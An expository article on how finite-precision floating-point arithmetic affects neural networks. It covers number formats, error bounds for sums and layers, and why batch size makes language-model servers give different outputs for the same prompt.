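# Rounding Error in Neural Networks: How Finite-Precision Arithmetic Changes Model Behaviour and What Can Be Proved About It

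## Floating-point numbers and rounding

Rounding error is the difference between the exact result of an arithmetic operation and the nearest number that a computer's number format can store. Computers use a fixed number of bits for each value, and most exact results need more, so the hardware rounds nearly every time it calculates. A neural network consists almost entirely of such calculations. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The large language model behind a chatbot can perform trillions of these operations to write a sentence or two. Each error is tiny, but together these errors can change a model's answer, disrupt its training, or make the deployed model behave differently from the one its developers tested.

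In *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947), von Neumann and Goldstine set out to derive rigorous error estimates for inverting large matrices, assuming that every number stays between −1 and 1 and has a fixed number of digits. In *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948), Alan Turing found that the errors in the usual methods of solving linear equations were "normally quite moderate", although others had feared they would grow exponentially.

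### How a format stores a number

Keeping every number between −1 and 1 takes constant rescaling. Floating-point numbers avoid most of that work in the way scientific notation does: 3450 becomes 3.45 × 10³ and 0.0486 becomes 4.86 × 10⁻², with three digits each. Computers do this in base two. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, writes a stored number as

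(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand

The sign takes one bit. The exponent field stores the power of two plus an offset, a constant of the format that allows for negative powers. The significand field holds the digits after the binary point. For example, 5.5 is 1.375 × 2², or 1.011 × 2² with the first factor in binary. Its sign bit is 0, its significand field starts with 011, and in a 32-bit format with an offset of 127 its exponent field holds 129. The 1 before the point is the same for every normal number, so the hardware does not store it, which gives the format an extra bit of precision.

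More exponent bits give a wider range of sizes, and more significand bits (also called fraction or mantissa bits) give finer steps. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. BF16, a 16-bit format, has a gap of 1/128 between 1 and 2 but a gap of 8 between 1024 and 2048, so it can store 1032 and 1040 but no number between them.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two common 16-bit formats, and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines the two 8-bit formats. The names of the 8-bit formats give the number of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits. The last column of the table gives half the distance from 1 to the next representable number.

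| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 | Unit roundoff (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 + 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.00000012 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1 + 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.000977 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 + 2⁻⁷ ≈ 1.007812 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1 + 2⁻³ = 1.125 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.06 |
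| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1 + 2⁻² = 1.25 | 2⁻³ ≈ 0.13 |

Speed is the main reason to accept such coarse numbers. Carson lists the peak rate of NVIDIA's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second in FP32, 1,979 trillion in either 16-bit format and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Numbers with fewer bits also take less memory and less time to move.

FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently between exponent and fraction. According to Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, FP16 was standardized only for storage. Its narrow range caused problems when developers began to train networks in it, and experiments at Google suggested that training is more sensitive to range than to precision. BF16 therefore keeps all eight exponent bits of FP32 and has fewer fraction bits than FP16. Among the 8-bit formats, Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and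 for the intermediate values a network computes, and E5M2 for gradients, which are used to adjust the weights during training.

### Rounding and the standard model

Before the IEEE 754 standard of 1985, computer makers chose their own rounding rules, and the same program could give different results on different machines. The standard requires correct rounding, which means that each basic operation must return the same value as if the hardware had computed the exact result and then rounded it. By default, the hardware rounds to the nearest number in the format, and in a tie it picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero.

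The spacing between floating-point numbers determines how large this error can be. Between 1 and 2, FP16 numbers lie 2⁻¹⁰ apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a real number by at most 2⁻¹¹. Since the number is at least 1, the relative error is also at most 2⁻¹¹. Between 2 and 4, the gaps and the numbers are both twice as large, so the limit on relative error stays the same, as it does throughout the rest of the range above. This limit is called the unit roundoff, u. It bounds the relative error that rounding to nearest can cause in one operation without overflow or underflow.

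The unit roundoff is an upper bound on the relative error from rounding a number, and the actual error can be far smaller. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of storing 1.00012 in three formats. FP32 is off by about 0.00000004. FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1.0, so both are off by 0.00012, even though FP16's unit roundoff is eight times smaller than BF16's.

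Numerical analysts condense all this into the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. Write fl(x op y) for the computed result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two stored numbers x and y. Then

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u,

provided that nothing overflows or underflows. The computed result is the exact one times a factor very close to 1. Nobody needs to know d, only its largest possible size, and this is what makes long calculations tractable on paper: a program with a million roundings becomes ordinary algebra with a million small unknowns.

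The model guarantees less than correct rounding does. *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of Nicholas Higham's textbook on numerical accuracy, points out that the model does not require d to be zero when the exact result fits the format. The model also fails on some hardware. Several Cray supercomputers lacked an extra digit in their subtraction circuits, so the computed difference between a power of two and the number just below it was either twice the correct value or zero.

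Most processors now follow IEEE 754, but Boldo and colleagues warn that specialised machine-learning cores often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, so researchers have to infer the rules from carefully chosen test inputs. IEEE has had a working group on the problem for some years. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes the planned standard as a family of binary formats, defined by a few parameters, and their operations. IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* reached version 4.0 in June 2026 and was still a draft.

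### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c) as it does in ordinary arithmetic. Three-digit decimals are enough to show why. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4.

- Starting from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1004 again and rounds to 1000 again. The result is 1000.
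- Starting from the right, 4 + 4 is 8, exactly. Then 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

The exact sum is 1008. With three decimal digits, u is 0.005, and every rounding stays within that bound. Rounding 1004 to 1000, for example, gives a relative error of about 0.004. The results differ because the first order adds each 4 separately and rounds it away both times, while the second adds the 4s together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result.

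The same thing happens in BF16. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 is added earlier, each small number is rounded away separately and the total is 1.0. In FP32 both orders give the same result to the last bit for these numbers, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 the last bits depend on the order even in FP32.

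In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines summed eight numbers, four values and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computed sums took 102 different values. The largest was below 10⁻¹⁶, but even an error that small can cause problems if a later step divides by the sum.

### Cancellation, overflow and underflow

Cancellation is the loss of accurate digits when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For example, a three-digit machine stores 1.236 and 1.214 as 1.24 and 1.21, each off by about a third of a percent. The exact difference is 0.022, but the machine returns 0.03, an error of 36 percent. The subtraction adds no error of its own, since 1.24 − 1.21 is exactly 0.03. *Floating Point Arithmetic* gives a theorem that floating-point subtraction is exact when the two numbers are close enough. But subtracting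 removes the leading digits the numbers share, so the earlier rounding errors in the last digit make up much of the result.

Overflow happens when a result is larger than the largest number in the format. In FP16, 300 × 300 overflows because 90,000 exceeds the maximum of 65,504. IEEE formats then return infinity. Infinity minus infinity, or zero times infinity, gives NaN ("not a number"). Any arithmetic on a NaN returns NaN, so one overflow early in a network can turn everything computed from it into NaN.

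E4M3 has no infinity. Its designers reused most of the bit patterns for special values as ordinary numbers, which raised the largest value from 240 to 448 but left open how to convert anything larger. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with reference values for checking implementations, documents two conventions. Converting 1000 to E4M3 gives 448 under one and NaN under the other, which a library for Google's chips follows. The published specification permits both. A network may keep running on the wrong 448 without anyone noticing, whereas a NaN ruins the output in a way that is hard to miss.

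Underflow is the opposite failure, in which a nonzero result is too small for the format. Most formats soften it with subnormal numbers, which drop the implicit leading 1 and fill the space just above zero in even steps, but have fewer accurate digits. In E4M3 the smallest positive normal number is 2⁻⁶, about 0.016, and the smallest positive subnormal is 2⁻⁹. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of 8-bit arithmetic on an AMD chip, notes that values below 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001, round to zero, so a probability of one in two thousand would become zero.

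The standard model fails when a nonzero number rounds to zero, because the relative error is then 100 percent. Carson observes that overflow usually makes a calculation fail entirely, while underflow may be harmless or may destroy a property that the calculation relied on, such as a matrix having an inverse. To guard against these problems, a program usually scales each block of numbers before converting it to FP8. It multiplies the block by a factor that brings the largest number near the top of the format's range, and divides the factor out afterwards.

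### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is itself a sum of products, commonly thousands of them. A program can add these products in different orders, and the order can affect the last digits of every entry.

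Attention, a part of each layer, lets a token use information from the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and with each earlier token's key to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values using these weights. After the last layer, a matrix product gives a score, called a logit, to each possible next token in the model's vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

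A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities, and attention uses it for its weights as well. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A logit of 12 has an exponential of about 163,000, which is too large for FP16, so applying the formula directly in that format would cause an overflow. To avoid this, engineers subtract the largest logit from every logit first, or they run the softmax in FP32 while keeping the weights in 16 bits, a practice that Yuan and colleagues mention.

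The program then picks a token. It can draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the probabilities are computed, controls how random the draw is. Or the program can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text every time. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so each choice becomes part of the input to all later ones.

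Most neural networks run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. A low-level program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as a matrix product. A server keeps the cores busy by grouping requests from different users into a batch. To use the cores well, a kernel may split a long sum into pieces and then add the partial sums. The best split can depend on the batch size, so the reduction order, the order in which the terms are added, can depend on it too.

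### Tests and proofs

A developer can test whether a kernel is accurate enough by running it on some inputs and comparing the results with reliable ones. A test covers only the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions.

When there are few possible inputs, testing can amount to a proof. An 8-bit format has 256 bit patterns, so a multiplication circuit has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and all of them can be checked. FP32 has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A kernel that takes a single 32 × 32 matrix of FP32 numbers has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible inputs, so testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them.

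Formal methods are techniques for stating in exact mathematical language what a program or circuit must do and proving that it does so, usually with a computer checking the proof. Boldo and colleagues trace the growing importance of formal methods in computer arithmetic to the years after the Pentium FDIV bug, a flaw in the division unit of a 1990s Intel processor. They also note that proofs about arithmetic algorithms can be so long and tedious that few people read them and mistakes may go unnoticed, so many researchers now write them for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

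In summer 2026 GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, held a contest for the fastest kernel for QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two simpler factors. The winner ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's own routine. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) tested the five best entries, all of which had passed the contest's accuracy tests, on 1,050 cases from the contest's own generator under the same accuracy rules. The winner failed 155, the other four failed 46, 327, 3 and 357, and the baseline failed none. Four of the five entries contained code that recognized the generator's matrices and treated them specially, so some of the original passes depended more on the test matrices than on the method.

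An error bound, a proved upper limit on how far a computed result can lie from the exact one, does not have this weakness, since it covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a library of such bounds, which they currently prove in the standard model, where no operation overflows or underflows. They leave checking whether a given kernel on a given chip meets that condition to future work. They also do not accept a kernel just because it stays within a bound, because worst-case bounds are often so loose that a poor kernel can satisfy them.

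## How rounding errors add up inside a neural network

Worst-case bounds are loose because they cover the case where every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. The bounds for dot products, layers and whole networks build on the bound for a plain sum, which takes only a few lines to derive.

### Adding a list of numbers

Suppose a program adds four numbers, x₁ to x₄, from left to right. Under the standard model, each addition multiplies the new total by a factor 1 + d, with |d| ≤ u. The first addition returns (x₁ + x₂)(1 + d₁). The program then adds x₃, which brings in a factor 1 + d₂, and finally x₄, which brings in 1 + d₃. Multiplied out, the computed sum is

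(x₁ + x₂)(1 + d₁)(1 + d₂)(1 + d₃) + x₃(1 + d₂)(1 + d₃) + x₄(1 + d₃).

Each number picks up one factor for every addition it goes through. In a list of n numbers that is at most n − 1 factors, and their product differs from 1 by at most about (n − 1)u. So

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ about (n − 1)u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

The "about" is needed because the estimate leaves out products of small errors such as d₁d₂. To account for them, numerical analysts replace ku, for k roundings, with γₖ = ku/(1 − ku), which is valid only if ku is less than 1. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a library of machine-checked proofs that covers this kind of accumulation and includes selected results from all 28 chapters of Higham's textbook.

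The bound on the error is proportional to the sum of the numbers' absolute values. If all the numbers are positive, this equals the sum itself. If large positive and negative numbers cancel, the sum may be tiny and the permitted error many times larger than the sum.

A program can also add neighbours in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on. Eight numbers take three rounds and 4,096 numbers take twelve, so each number goes through only log₂ n additions, and log₂ n replaces n − 1 in the bound. The total number of additions stays the same. Splitting the list into blocks gives part of the benefit. With 64 blocks of 64 numbers, a number goes through at most 63 additions inside its block and 63 more when the program adds the block totals, for a maximum of 126 instead of 4,095. The numerical package MATLAB has summed in blocks since its R2020b release, according to a note on Nicholas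 Higham's blog page *Can We Solve Linear Algebra Problems at Extreme Scale and Low Precisions?* (2021). GPU kernels that split a sum between cores for speed get a similar gain in accuracy.

### A dot product with 4,096 terms

A dot product multiplies n weights by n inputs and adds the products. Each product is rounded once when it is computed and up to n − 1 more times during the addition, so the error is at most about n·u times the sum of the absolute values of the products, where u is the unit roundoff.

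For n = 4,096, or 2¹², the factor nu in FP32 is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², about 0.00024. In BF16 it is 2¹² × 2⁻⁸ = 16, so γₙ is undefined. A bound of 16 times the sum of the absolute values is useless, because a program that always returned zero would have an error no larger than that sum.

Sums in BF16 can go badly wrong. Suppose all 4,096 products equal 1 and the program adds them one at a time. The total climbs correctly to 256. From there the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers is 2, so 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the tie rule rounds it to 256. Every later addition gives the same result, so the program returns 256 instead of 4,096, an error of 94 percent. Adding in pairs gives exactly 4,096, because every partial sum is a power of two.

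Chips built for neural networks generally avoid this problem by keeping the running total in FP32. A BF16 number has eight significant bits, counting the implicit leading 1, so the product of two has at most 16. FP32 holds 24, so the multiplication is exact unless it overflows or underflows. The 4,096 additions then contribute an error of at most about 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute values of the products. The hardware rounds to BF16 only once, at the end, with a relative error of at most 1/256, and avoiding thousands of these coarser roundings is part of why BF16 works in practice.

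If the 4,096 products are independent and normally distributed around zero, the sum of their absolute values is typically about 51 times as large as the magnitude of their sum. Relative to the result, even the FP32 guarantee therefore weakens from 0.024 percent to a little over 1 percent.

### When rounding errors cancel

The worst case requires every error to have the same sign and the maximum size. In *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, Mary considers this intuitively very unlikely. Some results round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, their total behaves like a random walk, which after n steps of size u has typically moved about √n × u from its start. For large n, by the central limit theorem, the size of the total is below 3√n × u with a probability of about 99.7 percent.

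In 1961 James Wilkinson proposed replacing n with its square root as a rule of thumb. In 2019 Higham and Mary turned the rule into a theorem for a wide class of algorithms. A later version by Connolly, Higham and Mary replaces independence with the weaker assumption that each rounding error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. Under this assumption, for any positive λ, a product of n factors 1 + d differs from 1 by at most about λ√n × u with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). For λ = 3 this probability is 97.8 percent, somewhat less than the central limit theorem gives, but the bound does not require n to be large.

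For the dot product with 4,096 terms, with all the arithmetic in a single format, the factors are:

| Format | One by one, worst case (nu) | In pairs, worst case (13u) | One by one, square-root rule (√n × u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00024 | 0.0000008 | 0.000004 |
| FP16 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Rounding to nearest is deterministic, however, so the assumption can fail. In the sum of 4,096 ones, each addition after the total reaches 256 has an error of exactly −1. These errors are nearly the largest possible and all have the same sign. Under the square-root rule, the total error would be about 25 percent, but it is actually 94 percent. FP32 has the same problem, but only after about 16.8 million ones.

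Stochastic rounding removes the bias by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer neighbour more likely, so that the error averages zero. For example, it would round 257 to 256 half the time and to 258 the other half. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved that the assumption always holds under stochastic rounding. However, the program gives different results on each run unless it reuses the same random numbers. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) instead develops bounds that allow for errors with a nonzero average.

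Rounding errors also add up more slowly when the numbers being summed scatter around zero. If their typical size is s, the total after k additions is only about √k × s, so the next rounding error is at most about u√k × s. With random signs, these errors combine to at most roughly 0.7 × n × u × s, while the sum of the absolute values is about 0.8 × n × s, so their ratio stays close to u however long the list is. Higham and Mary proved a bound of this kind in 2020, with a constant in place of √n. The error still grows with √n relative to the sum itself, which is only about √n × s.

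### Forward and backward error

The expanded formula also shows that the computed sum is the exact sum of slightly different numbers. Likewise, a computed dot product is the exact dot product of the same inputs with slightly different weights, each changed by a relative amount of at most γₙ. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the data that would make the computed result exact. The forward error is the distance between the computed and exact results, relative to the exact result.

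The two can differ enormously. In the earlier example of cancellation, 1.236 − 1.214 on a three-digit machine, the backward error is about a third of a percent, but the forward error is 36 percent. The condition number, which measures how strongly a problem magnifies small changes in its data, connects them:

forward error ≤ condition number × backward error,

to a first approximation. For a subtraction, the condition number is the sum of the two sizes divided by the size of the difference, here 2.45/0.022, or about 111. Multiplying that by a third of a percent gives roughly the observed error.

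If the forward error is large but the backward error is small, the problem itself is sensitive, and changing the algorithm will not help much. A small backward error is also reassuring in a neural network because training leaves the last digits of the weights more or less arbitrary. A developer who would accept a model should also accept one whose weights differ by a millionth. But the change in the weights depends on the input, so the computed answers to two prompts correspond to two different altered networks.

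### How an error moves through a layer

Let x be the exact input to a layer and e the error inherited from earlier layers. Multiplying x + e by the weight matrix W gives Wx + We. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so the inherited error grows by at most that factor. The layer's own rounding adds a new error.

An activation function, a simple nonlinear function, then acts on each entry. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so it causes no rounding and never increases the distance between two vectors. For a layer with ReLU, then,

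error after the layer ≤ spectral norm × error before the layer + new rounding error.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) proves a layer-by-layer bound on rounding error using spectral norms, which measure the most each layer's matrix can stretch a vector. The bound applies to dense networks, in which each layer is a full matrix product. It accounts for underflow, and the paper gives conditions that rule out overflow. Such bounds grow quickly with depth because the stretch factors multiply. If each of 50 layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5, an early error can grow by a factor of about 600 million in the worst case. An actual error would grow that much only if it pointed in the most stretched direction at every layer.

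Large values that later cancel are a more realistic danger. Murray took a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, added 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change does almost nothing. In FP32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the useful signal loses most of its digits before the subtraction, and summing the inflated values in the output layer introduces further errors. The gap between the computed and exact outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude, but accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent.

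Other activation functions can shrink errors. For example, tanh flattens out near 1 for large inputs. At an input of 5, a 1 percent change in the input changes the output by only about 0.0009 percent, so most of the inherited error disappears.

Most language models also add each layer's output to its input, so any error in the input passes directly to the next layer. In BF16, rounding in this addition can discard the layer's contribution to an entry if that contribution is less than about 1/256 of the value already there.

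Normalization, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, can remove errors or magnify them. If every entry is 1 percent too large, dividing by the vector's overall size removes the error. Layer normalization, a common variant, first subtracts the mean of the entries, which can cause cancellation. For example, a vector with the entries 100.2, 100 and 99.8 has exact normalized values of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. BF16 numbers near 100 are half a unit apart, so all three entries round to 100, and subtracting the mean gives three zeros. Doing the normalization in FP32 would not help, because the differences between the entries were already lost when they were rounded to BF16.

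Softmax turns absolute errors in the logits into relative errors in the probabilities. If every logit is off by at most ε, the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula each change by a factor between exp(−ε) and exp(ε), so a probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε). BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding logits of that size to BF16 can shift each one by up to 0.0625 and change a probability by up to 13 percent. In FP32 the corresponding change is about two parts in a million.

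The effect is small when one token is much more likely than the others. A probability of 0.999 falls only to about 0.9989 in the worst case. When the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, the same shift can change which one the program picks.

### What analyses of whole networks prove

Some tools automatically track rounding errors through a particular network. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) translates Keras models into C++ and computes error bounds with interval and affine arithmetic. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that must contain it, but does not track how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 1 and 2, it computes x − x as a range from −1 to 1. Affine arithmetic tracks this dependence and returns 0.

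A general theorem covers every network of a given shape. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, prove that the computed output of a network is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights in each layer. In a layer with n inputs, the relative change to any weight is at most about

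(n + ℓ/κ)u.

The n comes from the dot products, as before. The activation function contributes ℓ/κ, where ℓ is the largest error of its implementation, in units of u, and κ is the function's condition number at its input. Each layer has its own bound, which does not grow with the number of layers. Depth affects the forward error through the condition number of the whole network.

A function with a small condition number κ is insensitive to errors in its input, but a small κ makes the term ℓ/κ large because the backward error measures how far the weights would have to move to reproduce a rounding error in the output. On the flat part of tanh, even a small change in the output takes a large change in the weights. At an input of 5, with ℓ = 2, the term is about 2,200, several times the contribution of a layer with 500 inputs. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore suggest giving activation functions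 priority for extra precision, and say that fully connected layers tolerate low precision fairly well.

They also derive three probabilistic bounds. The numbers in the last column below are for FP32, with n = 500, ℓ = 2, κ = 1 and λ = 1.

| Assumption | Bound on the relative change in a weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model and a limit on activation errors | (n + ℓ/κ)u | 0.00003 |
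| Errors in the dot products average zero | (λ√n + ℓ/κ)u | 0.0000015 |
| Activation errors average zero as well | λ√(n + ℓ²/κ²) × u | 0.0000013 |
| Errors in the dot products average zero, and so do the weights | (c + ℓ/κ)u, with c about 2.5 | 0.0000003 |

In this example, the worst-case bound is about 110 times the bound for zero-mean weights. The two are nearly equal on the flat part of tanh, where the activation term dominates all four bounds.

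To test the bounds, Beuzeville and colleagues ran networks in FP32 and compared the results with the same calculations in 64-bit arithmetic. They could not compute the backward error directly, so they approximated the network by a linear function and solved an optimization problem for the smallest change in the weights and input that would reproduce the FP32 output. The first tests used a single tanh layer with random weights. With positive weights and inputs, the fully probabilistic bound matched the error almost exactly. With weights and inputs scattered around zero, it overestimated the error, and the bound for zero-mean weights was closer.

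They then trained two networks to classify small pictures of clothing, to about 90 percent accuracy, and measured the errors on ten test images throughout training. The fully probabilistic bound followed the changes in the errors but again overestimated them, while the bound for zero-mean weights was much closer. A convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, had about a tenth of the backward error of a fully connected one but a forward error of the same order, so its condition number was about ten times larger.

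The probabilistic curves in these tests are estimates, because they use λ = 1, where the theorem's lower bound on the probability, 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), is negative and so guarantees nothing. A guarantee must also hold for every weight at once. For the 897,000 weights of the fully connected network, a 99 percent guarantee would need λ to be about 6.2, which makes the √n terms about six times larger. The experiments computed each dot product term by term, to match the theory. Beuzeville and colleagues expect their bounds to be more pessimistic for kernels that add in blocks, as GPU kernels commonly do.

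These networks are tiny by current standards. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) measured rounding errors in much larger models, including the language model Qwen3-8B, on four types of GPU. They compared the errors in individual operations, such as one matrix product, with worst-case bounds in FP32. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. They did not carry worst-case bounds through a whole deep network, because the bounds would become far too loose.

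Measurements in BF16 also show little growth in rounding error. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that looks for bugs in training runs spread over many chips and must distinguish them from ordinary rounding. To estimate rounding error, the tool adds a small disturbance to a model's input and records how far the intermediate values and gradients move. In a GPT model trained partly in BF16, the estimated errors in both stayed around the size of a single BF16 rounding error. Llama models and Mamba, which has a different design, showed similar patterns.

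An error bound far above the actual error can still show where precision matters most. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El Arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) analyses the forward error of each output of a layer separately and uses the result to choose the precision for adding up each dot product. Dot products whose terms nearly cancel need more digits than those whose terms mostly have the same sign, and both kinds can occur in one layer.

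## Why a server can give different results for the same prompt

A program that adds the same numbers in the same order on the same chip makes the same rounding errors every time. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, so something besides rounding must change between runs.

### The thread-order explanation

Many people attribute these differences to the GPU's parallelism. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they can finish in a different order on each run. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the total can vary too. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation in a 2025 preprint, writing that operations "across multiple threads can yield different results based on execution order".

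Horace He of Thinking Machines quoted that passage in September 2025 and argued that it does not describe how language models run. The order in which cores finish can matter only if a kernel uses atomic additions. An atomic addition lets many cores add to the same place in memory without losing any contribution, but the contributions can arrive in any order. If 100 cores each atomically add one element of a list to the same total, two runs can give different sums.

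The forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into logits, normally contains no atomic additions. A batch usually holds enough separate sums to keep the cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums. When a kernel splits a sum between cores, it can store the partial sums and then add them in a fixed order, which takes little extra time. As a check, He multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random BF16 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was bitwise identical.

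Training is an exception, because a common attention kernel for the backward pass, which computes gradients, uses atomic additions. One implementation avoids them but does 40 percent more arithmetic. Some served models that use LoRA adapters, small extra matrices that tailor a model to a task, are also exceptions. According to *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the open-source serving program vLLM, the program's kernel for these adapters normally uses atomic additions. vLLM's deterministic mode instead splits the sum into eight fixed pieces and adds them in a fixed order.

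Yuan and colleagues compared twelve set-ups under greedy decoding, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Every comparison changed the batch size or the hardware, so the experiments do not isolate thread timing, and the differences the team found fit He's account at least as well as their own.

vLLM's *Reproducibility* also supports He's explanation. For offline jobs, which work through a given set of prompts, it suggests either making the scheduling deterministic or turning on batch-invariant kernels. If thread timing changed the sums, a fixed schedule would not be enough. On a live server only the kernels help, because nobody controls which requests arrive together.

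### How other people's requests change a sum

A server's batch size depends on its traffic and can affect how a kernel splits its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers. If the batch has one row, the kernel gives half of it to each of two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, the kernel can keep both cores busy with whole rows, so each core adds a + b + c + d from left to right.

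On the three-digit machine used earlier, the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 sums to 1010 if two cores split it and to 1000 if one core adds it from left to right. The row therefore gives 1010 when it is alone in the batch and 1000 when the batch contains three other rows, although both calculations are repeatable.

Thinking Machines showed the same effect on a real GPU by computing the first row of a matrix product in two ways. The test multiplied only the first row of a large matrix by a second matrix, then multiplied the whole first matrix by the second. The largest difference between the two versions of the row was 1,669.25. This is an extreme case because the products in each sum run from about a million down to minus a million. A running total can therefore reach a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, before most of it cancels.

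A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker property, position invariance, which means that a request's result stays the same if it moves to another place in a batch of the same size. They found that the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalization are position-invariant but not batch-invariant.

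A server without batch-invariant kernels can still be deterministic for its operator, who would get identical results from identical batches. But a user sees only one of the requests in the batch, and the others vary with the traffic, so the same prompt can give that user different results. Horace He notes that the problem also affects servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips.

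### Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention

Operations that process each number separately, such as activation functions, involve no sums, and their results do not depend on batch size in common GPU libraries. Thinking Machines therefore had to fix only the three operations that add numbers.

Normalization is the simplest example of how batch size can change rounding. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The kernel has to add up the squares. With a large batch, each core handles whole vectors, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the rounding. The fix is to compute each sum on a single core at every batch size. This makes small batches run less efficiently, but they contain little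 work.

In matrix multiplication, a kernel cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which computes all the dot products for its entries. Cutting a 1,024 by 1,024 output into 128 by 128 tiles gives only 64 tiles. The H100 chips in one later study had 114 cores each, so 50 would be idle. To use them, kernels split individual dot products across cores. This is called split-K because K is the usual name for the dimension being summed.

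Tile size also matters because GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called tensor cores, whose instructions work on whole tiles and may each add in a different internal order. An instruction for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so the library switches to one for fewer rows. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

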